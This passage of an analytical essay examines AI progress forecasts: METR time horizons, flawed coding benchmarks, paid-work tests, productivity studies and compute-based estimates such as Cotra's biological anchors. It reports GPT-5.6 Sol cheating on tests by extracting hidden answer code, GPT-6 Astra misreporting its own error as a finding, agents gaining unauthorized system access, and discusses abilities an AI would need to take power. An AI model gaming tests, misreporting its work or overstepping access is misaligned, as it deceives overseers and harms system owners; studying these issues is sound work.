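METR's confidence intervals are wide because it has few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more, so METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. No task is longer than 30 hours.

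Near this upper limit, statistical choices matter a great deal. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalized steep curves and so made all of them too shallow. The correction cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. (Estimates in the table up to Opus 4.5 predate it.) METR then tested other reasonable choices:

- **Public tasks:** leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent, to about seven hours, mostly because of its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.
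- **Errors in task length:** correcting for them might reduce the horizons of the best models by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent.
- **Failures on easy tasks:** METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon *fell* from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to accommodate a few odd failures and became steeper.

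A better record should not produce a lower score, so the last result is a good reason to ignore small differences between neighboring models. The long-run trend is much more reliable, because a factor-of-two error in one horizon is small beside a rise from two seconds to half a day, a factor of more than 20,000.

Cheating can also make test results unreliable. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer (METR 2026). METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such attempts. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

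METR has since changed what it measures. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's evaluations of public models on such work. Newsroom America, relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, writes that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The trend therefore seems to have continued beyond what the older tasks could measure, at least for work that a program can check.

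### From 16 hours to a working year

A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times 16 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon is therefore about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128) from a horizon of one working year. The table starts from 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker.

| Doubling time | Models in the trend | Growth per year | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
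|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 17x | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 7x | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 207 days | 2019–2025 | 3.4x | April 2028 | April 2030 |

The fastest trend takes about 20 months to reach tasks as long as a working year, and the slowest takes about four years. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend lines to the same two milestones, leaving out models with time horizons above 16 hours. It presents the dates it gets as extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace products.

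AI systems would reach the one-year horizon after 2100 only if the doubling time were longer than ten and a half years, which is more than 18 times the longest estimate in the table.

Errors in the starting point matter much less than errors in the rate. If METR's tests overestimated the models' time horizon, and it was really 1.6 hours instead of 16, reaching a working year would take 3.3 more doublings, which would add less than two years at the 207-day rate. If the doubling time became twice as long, the four-year wait would become eight years. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about their own forecast, which put a one-month horizon in mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. That interval covers only noise in the data, and most of their uncertainty is about whether the trend will change and whether the tasks represent real work.

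### Exponential, faster or leveling off?

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential curve because it explained at least 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon from 2019 to 2025. A straight line fitted poorly, and so did a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. They had only 12 frontier models to fit, so they judged that a more flexible curve would be more likely to follow noise than to predict well.

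A curve that fits past test results well may not predict future ones. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so we can't tell from test results alone whether growth will level off, or when. Any argument for a plateau has to rest on other evidence, such as limits on money, power or data.

There is also a logical argument that if AGI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. If an AGI could complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50 percent, no task would be too long for it and its 50 percent horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity. This argument does not show that AGI will arrive, or when growth would become faster than exponential.

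Small changes in the shape of the curve shift near-term dates a lot. The table below shows how long it would take to get from 16 hours to a working year under different assumptions, if the first doubling takes seven months.

| Growth after the first seven months | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 3 years |
| Every doubling takes seven months | 4 years |
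| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 5.5 years |
| The horizon grows by 16 hours every seven months | 72 years |
| The horizon levels off below 2,000 hours | Never |

In the first row, the horizon would become infinite after 70 months, because the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Researchers have little data on how quickly doubling times might shrink. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the time-horizon study's main authors points out that changing this assumption alone can move the arrival of the first "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050 in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

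In the fourth row, growth is linear instead of exponential. That would be a drastic slowdown, but the horizon still reaches a working year in about 2098. Whether growth is exponential or faster is therefore almost irrelevant to the claim about 2100. The extrapolation would fail if progress hit a ceiling or slowed even more severely than a switch to linear growth.

The time-horizon scale may be as much of a problem as the curve fitted to it. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with its length. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.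 Models crossed most of the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so their growing horizons overstated their progress in those years.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it to hours, as the ECI does. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published trend almost exactly. This supports the view that past progress was steady, but it gives less support to the specific hours METR reports. They see no reason why the relationship between difficulty and task length should stay the same for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly with length beyond that point, horizons could grow quickly with little improvement in ability, and if it rises steeply, horizons could seem to level off while ability keeps improving steadily.

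### Why a one-year horizon is not human-level AI

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be far shorter. METR's January 2026 note reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software tasks, but the note puts its horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

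The tasks are also unusually tidy. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. The average task had about three of them and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would involve nine to 15. For tasks of the same length, each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. However, success rates improved as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

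Most jobs that last a year involve managers, colleagues and customers, but METR's tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 involved no ongoing interaction with people. According to the January note, there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or could do the whole job alone, because no task in the collection distinguishes the two. A 50 percent success rate is also far too low for work in which errors are serious or hard to detect. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

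AI systems that could complete long tasks only in software would still matter. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a system that could complete month-long tasks, even at 50 percent reliability, would transform society or be capable of catastrophic harm. Such a system might also meet Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability.

A lag in some fields need not rule out human-level AI by 2100, as long as those fields are improving too. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, with different starting levels. A field in which time horizons are 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or about four years at seven months per doubling. At that rate, a two-minute horizon would grow to a working year in 16 doublings, or a little over nine years. Nobody has shown that physical tasks such as making coffee follow the same trend, and robots may improve much more slowly than software.

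Judgment is harder to place on such a curve, and without a measured trend there is no doubling time to extrapolate. In METR's November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at rating philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

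## Do gains on tests carry over to real work and to dangerous abilities?

The argument from progress depends on systems with better test scores also doing better at the work the tests stand in for. This may not hold if answers leak into the training data (contamination), if scorers reject good work or accept bad work, if the tasks are much tidier than real ones, or if developers train their models for the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare training for the test to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

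### Two faulty coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was a standard coding test from August 2024 until early 2026. In each of its 500 problems, a model reads a description of a fault in real open-source software and tries to repair it, and hidden tests then check the repair. OpenAI chose the problems from 1,699 candidates after three engineers had reviewed each one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another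 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

These faults make models look worse than they are, while contamination makes them look better. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For at least some problems, each model could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled a required parameter from the software's release notes.

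Those 31 problems make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen by about as much, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI concluded that further gains no longer reflected meaningful improvement in software development. The audit supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because it showed that the models had seen some of the problems but did not measure how much this raised their scores.

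OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic problems. The best models' score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken problems, and a separate team of engineers found 249. Some of the tests were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

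Even so, broken problems can't explain the whole rise. If models had gone from failing every broken problem to passing every one, their scores would have risen by about 30 points, and the other 27 of the 57 would have to come from sound problems. Contamination may have inflated results on those too, but in its earlier audit OpenAI found much less of it in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. These faults are a good reason to ignore a gain of a few points near the top of a benchmark, but they don't justify dismissing a rise of more than 50.

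To give benchmarks some protection, Sarma and colleagues recommend adding new questions every month, having a program generate questions at the moment of testing, and keeping test sets secret under strict access controls. They also want organizations outside the leading laboratories to run the tests. Developers' own comparisons can be hard to interpret even when the questions are sound. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

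### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index addresses the tidiness problem by using work that clients paid for. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, product designs, animations, audio and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports medians of 11.5 hours and $200 per project. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good, so the score doesn't depend on an automatic test. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

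| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in less than a year, from about six projects to 38. Better models account for only part of this increase. In the original tests, each system could spend up to $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* raises the limit to $50 for the newest models, or $150 for Fable 5, and pairs each model with a separate AI critic that inspects its output and sends it back for revision. These changes give a fairer picture of what current systems can do, but they make the trend look steeper than it would if only the models had changed.

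The same researchers tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. They adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, then applied it to two new ones. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while the human judges accepted 6.3 percent and 8.3 percent. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge would notice this only by opening the 3D model in design software, which AI agents still do poorly. The AI judge ranked the systems correctly, but a benchmark with automatic judges can exaggerate progress most for the newest models, which are the ones people most want to measure.

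A time horizon measured on software tasks can't simply be applied to remote work in general. On METR's software tasks, models succeed less often as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall with the time the work took a professional. Models finish some long coding and digital art jobs in minutes but fail at shorter jobs, such as transcribing music.

Hong and colleagues tested models on regular work at their employer, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it sets for staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Models could score this high and still automate very few projects, because a client usually needs all the requirements met. If a project has ten independent requirements and a model has an 83 percent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten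 in about 16 percent of projects. With a 95 percent chance for each, it would meet all ten in about 60 percent.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their word budget so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

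Hong (2026) later tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and again found that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees. But the set of tasks is becoming harder as models improve. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can do lowers the average score, so a constant score on such a test could hide progress.

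OpenAI's GDPval covers professional tasks in a wider range of fields. Experts write the tasks privately, which reduces contamination, and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on an internal second version with longer projects. Without an absolute score, the gain shows improvement but not how close the model is to professional work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise. They also warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes work that involves talking to clients or whose success becomes clear only after a long time.

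### More code, but not many more releases

Companies already use AI heavily for programming, so its effects there are the easiest to measure. In an early trial in 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed afterward that it had made them 20 percent faster.

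METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. In early 2026 it estimated that developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, but the confidence interval included zero. Many participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the largest time savings.

Larger studies since then show much more code being written. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose management had told them to double their output. AI came to write about 90 percent of the proposed changes to the company's software. The number of proposals grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

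The company accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes, even though the AI-written ones were larger. This is only modest evidence of quality, because the company also began to approve some changes automatically. AI-written changes took 22 percent longer from start to finish than comparable human ones. Accepted changes also aren't necessarily valuable to users, and we can't tell from the growth in proposals how much the company's output of useful software increased.

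*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the effects of AI coding tools from code changes through to software releases and app use. It combined data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. The cumulative increase in saved code changes was 40 percent with tools that complete a line of code, 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with agents that work alone. But the number of projects rose only 50 percent and the number of releases 30 percent. Four large app stores gained a moderate number of new apps, with no increase in total use.

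The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favor is that people have become the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A standard formula shows how severe this is. Suppose that output Y depends equally on AI's contribution A and human effort H:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

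The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are only an illustration. If A and H both start at 1 and A rises 180 percent to 2.8, output rises by 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of AI would raise output by no more than 26 percent.

The size of the effect also depends on whom researchers study and when. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a program that looked for AI-written code in more than 30 million changes by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6 percent.

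These results are evidence against using the amount of code to measure economic progress, but they are less informative about what AI will be able to do. The formula's ceiling applies only as long as people have to do the human part. If AI learned to choose worthwhile products, review changes reliably and find out what customers wanted, the bottleneck would disappear. People still do most of this work partly because AI lacks some of the necessary abilities and partly because of habit, law and trust. App use may also have stayed flat simply because people have only so many hours a day to spend on apps.

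### Mathematics without an answer key

Unsolved problems in mathematics help check for contamination, because no solution exists for a model to memorize. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that mathematicians have not formally validated the result and may need several years to do so.

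In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many include proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every logical step. This check nearly rules out errors in the reasoning, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians cared about. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

Even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, a few hundred sound results would show that models can find things that were not in their training data. That would rule out memorization as a general explanation of their scores. It would not answer the objection about tidiness, because mathematics is perhaps the tidiest field. A problem has a fixed statement, a proof is either valid or not, and a model can try thousands of approaches using only computing time. Most business and political decisions have none of these advantages.

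### Which abilities would taking power require?

To disempower humanity, an AI would need some combination of long-term planning, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and perhaps the ability to act in the physical world. A model could be bad at bookkeeping or animation without being any less dangerous, so average scores on tasks from across the economy are a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

The evidence is best for hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected organization.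 But during tests and training in 2026, AI agents from leading developers gained unauthorized access to real outside systems.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, reported in June 2026 that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In earlier experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

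These results are strong evidence about conversations with strangers, but much weaker evidence about winning over a general or a company director, who has advisers, stronger loyalties and more reason to be suspicious. Changing average opinion by a large amount is also different from getting one particular person to do something harmful. But someone who wanted to influence many people would not need to persuade any particular one.

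There is much less evidence about long-term planning and strategy. METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, and typical projects in the Remote Labor Index take less than half that. Neither test includes an opponent who changes tactics over several months. The failures at Epoch AI suggest a weakness that would matter in a long plan, since GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery and carried on. A separate AI critic may partly fix this weakness. The Center for AI Safety found that models were too optimistic about their own work, and that results improved when such a critic examined it. It is unclear whether a critic could catch a bad strategy before its consequences appeared.

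### Robots and the physical world

The gap between what tests measure and what people can do may be largest in physical work. The Remote Labor Index, GDPval and METR's software tasks all leave it out. By METR's rough estimate, one model's time horizon was about 60 times shorter for making coffee than for software.

There are good reasons for robots to lag behind language models. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written. No comparable record exists of the forces and movements involved in plumbing or nursing, so developers must collect that data, often by having people operate robots remotely. A program can attempt a coding problem thousands of times at once, while a robot practices in real time and can break things. Simulations help, but they don't reproduce soft materials, loose cables and friction well.

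Reliability can take a long time even after an impressive demonstration. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix only in 2020. It took 11 years to get one kind of machine to do one job in a favorable place. A robot that could work in any home or on any building site would be much harder to make reliable. Still, several such periods in a row would fit between now and 2100.

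How much this matters depends on which kind of AI is in question. High-level machine intelligence includes every physical task, so slow progress in robotics could delay it until decades after AI surpasses people at desk work. An AI trying to take power could get people to do physical work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. But it would still depend on them to run power plants and chip factories and to make repairs, unless it had robots that could do that work.

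### Can uneven ability be enough?

AI ability is often called jagged, because a model may be far better than people at one task and far worse at a similar one. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick judges Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. He still finds the model well behind people in important areas, although simple errors are no longer the cause.

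Every such gap matters for a claim about AGI or HLMI, but many are irrelevant to whether an AI is dangerous. An AI that was an expert hacker but could not design a ring might come close to satisfying Carlsmith's first premise. An AI could also make up for skills it lacks by using other programs, hiring people over the internet or working with a human group that wanted power for itself.

The bottleneck argument limits this reply, because a plan to take power also has steps that must all succeed. An AI that found the weaknesses in a bank's computers but misjudged how the bank would respond might accomplish little. Repeated attempts would help less than they do on a benchmark, where failure has no consequences. A failed attack can alert defenders, who may repair the weakness or shut the system down. How uneven an AI's abilities could be without making its plan fail therefore depends partly on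 its opponents, and no benchmark yet measures this.

For the claim about 2100, the trend in scores on real work matters more than their current low level. Success has risen on both tests and paid projects. If success on paid projects had stayed at 2.5 percent while test scores climbed, that would be strong evidence that progress was mostly an artifact of testing. The most doubt remains about strategy, judgment and physical skill, where researchers have few good measurements for projecting a trend.

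## How much computing would human-level AI need?

Benchmarks and time horizons measure progress, but neither has a point that marks human-level ability. Another family of forecasts does without test scores. The forecaster estimates how much training compute would be enough for human-level or transformative AI, works out when a developer could afford that much, and takes that year as the forecast. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy. (TAI is transformative AI.)

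### The brain's computing rate

The human brain is the only known system with human-level ability, so most such estimates start there. In a separate report in 2020, Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to match it. One of his methods counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where neurons pass on signals, and each carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, so the total is about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to match the brain.

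Carlsmith's central estimate was 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. The true figure could be lower, because a computer might do the same work with fewer operations, or higher, because chemical processes inside neurons might also matter. He thought it unlikely that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

This range matters for whether human-level AI would be cheaper than human workers. Epoch AI, in its older essay on compute, assumed a price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. An hour of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would then cost $9. At the ends of Carlsmith's range, it would cost 9 cents or $900. But these are the costs of running a finished system with the right software. Developing that software requires training, and the brain's rate of computation doesn't show how much compute training would take.

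### Six estimates of the training compute

Cotra used several quantities from biology as starting points, or anchors, for estimating how much compute the search would take. All her estimates assume 2020 algorithms, so a developer using more efficient later algorithms would need less compute.

Three of her six hypotheses concern a neural network about as powerful as the brain. She assumed that it would use 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking at human speed. This is ten times the brain's rate, because engineers' designs may be less efficient than evolution's. If it resembled the largest networks of 2020, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Its training compute would be

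C = F × H × n

where F is the FLOP per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length and n is the number of training examples. The effective horizon is the amount of experience that the model needs for one useful piece of feedback on how well it is doing. Cotra expected n to grow a little more slowly than the number of parameters. The table simplifies this to one example per parameter.

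| Effective horizon | Example of what the model learns | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | To predict the next word | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 1 hour | To finish a short piece of work | 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 1 year | To master a new profession | 10³⁸ FLOP |

The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought that networks trained on quick feedback could handle customer calls, appointments and routine code. A transformative system might also need abilities such as learning an unfamiliar skill over several months. Evolution could select for such abilities only over whole lifetimes. But skills learned from quick feedback might carry over to long tasks, or people might break a long task into parts and judge each part.

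The fourth hypothesis is based on the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, because machines learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. She still considered the hypothesis unlikely. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million, and companies would probably have spent far more if doing so had been enough to transform the economy.

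Another estimate starts from the human genome, which holds only about 750 million bytes. That is too little to specify every connection, so evolution searched for a compact recipe for growing a brain. A developer who could search for a similar recipe would need far fewer parameters, although feedback on each version might still take years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network that grows from such a recipe.

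The last hypothesis is that training would take as much computing as evolution did. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ ancestral animals were alive at any time and that each performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, like a tiny worm. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons evolved, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Hypothesis | Typical requirement with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5% |
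| Network with a short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network with a medium horizon | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Network with a long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than evolution | No estimate | 10% |

The genome and medium-horizon figures come from the simplified formula, and the others are Cotra's. Thirty-five percent of the weight lies above the medium-horizon row and 35 percent below it, so the median requirement is around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP. This median is approximate because each row represents a distribution covering many powers of ten.

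The bottom row matters most for a claim about the whole century. Cotra gave a 90 percent chance that as much compute as evolution used, or less, would be enough if developers also had suitable data and training environments. She thought 75 percent was defensible, but could not see a case for 50 percent or less. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar used less compute than she estimated for a single second of evolution, yet could do far more than the first animals with neurons. Evolution was also wasteful, since its populations were larger than the search required and luck often decided which animals survived.

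### What happened to Cotra's forecast

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra projected the price of compute, the most a developer would spend on one training run, and the gains from better algorithms. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. She counted the bottom row as no transformative AI this century, so even unlimited growth in compute could not have raised the 2100 figure above 90 percent.

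By 2022 Cotra expected transformative AI sooner than she had before. *Timelines to Transformative AI* lists her personal estimates of its probability as 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander compared the forecast's assumptions with later data. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close. She left out the growing length of training runs, but this made little difference. Her serious error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, when the usual estimate for language models is threefold a year. Over six years, efficiency would improve about fivefold at her rate and more than 700-fold at the usual estimate.

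Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed score had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative system because researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score, whereas nobody could yet measure progress toward such a system. She also warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. By Astral Codex Ten's estimate, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year overall, but it grew 10.7x.

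METR's time horizons measure how long a task a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs for one piece of feedback in training. The same essay confuses the two when it argues that METR's results have ruled out Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, because models can already do tasks that take people hours and have not become AGI. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token now do such tasks, which is some evidence that models can learn to do long tasks from quick feedback.

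In 2025, a blogger writing as John C published a wider update, putting newer data into a model by Tom Davidson that extends Cotra's approach to include AI's contribution to AI research. Sarma and colleagues cite the result as moving the central date for human-level AI from 2040 to around 2030. But the faster growth measured in compute and efficiency moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from John C's judgment, which is closer to a guess, that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research. That judgment lowered the estimate of the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

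More data on growth cannot show how much compute human-level AI would need. Sarma and colleagues object that models of this kind assume, but don't demonstrate, a link between brain-like amounts of compute and AGI. They add that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's model or Davidson's.

### An upper bound from scaling laws

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which estimates the requirement without using biology. It estimates how much compute would be needed to train a model whose writing people could not tell from a human expert's. They argue that if readers cannot distinguish a model's research papers from a scientist's, the model can do the intellectual work of writing them.

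A scaling law makes this measurable. In the Hoffmann formula, L − E is the part of a model's error that training could remove. It also shows how easily a perfect judge, who knew exactly how people and the model each write, could tell them apart. With each token of human text, the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote it rises by L − E on average. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about

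k = ln 100 / (L − E) ≈ 4.6 / (L − E)

tokens. Hoffmann's results imply that L − E is about 0.25 for a model trained with roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, so a perfect judge would recognize its writing after about 18 tokens. To make that 10,000 tokens, the length of a research paper, L − E would have to fall about 540-fold. Under the simplified scaling law used earlier, that takes about 10¹⁸ times as much compute, or 10⁴² FLOP in total.

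Barnett and Besiroglu adjust for the fact that real readers are much worse than a perfect judge. The illustrative requirement would fall to about 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP if readers needed ten times as much text as a perfect judge, and to about 10²⁹ FLOP if they needed a hundred times as much.

The result is supposed to be an upper bound because imitating human papers is harder than showing the same ability in other ways. A model could write excellent papers in a style that everyone recognized as a machine's, or learn to do research with less computing through reinforcement learning. But the bound is very uncertain. At 10,000 tokens, L − E would be about 0.0005, much smaller than the uncertainty in E itself. Papers also report experiments that somebody carried out, and a model might imitate the text perfectly while inventing the results.

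Epoch AI used its compute-based framework to justify a probability of 47 percent for transformative AI before 2043.

### From effective compute to automation

All these methods estimate a single threshold, but AI will probably take over easier tasks well before it can do the hardest ones. In 2025, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which represents this gradual change by combining a forecast of AI's abilities with a model of the economy.

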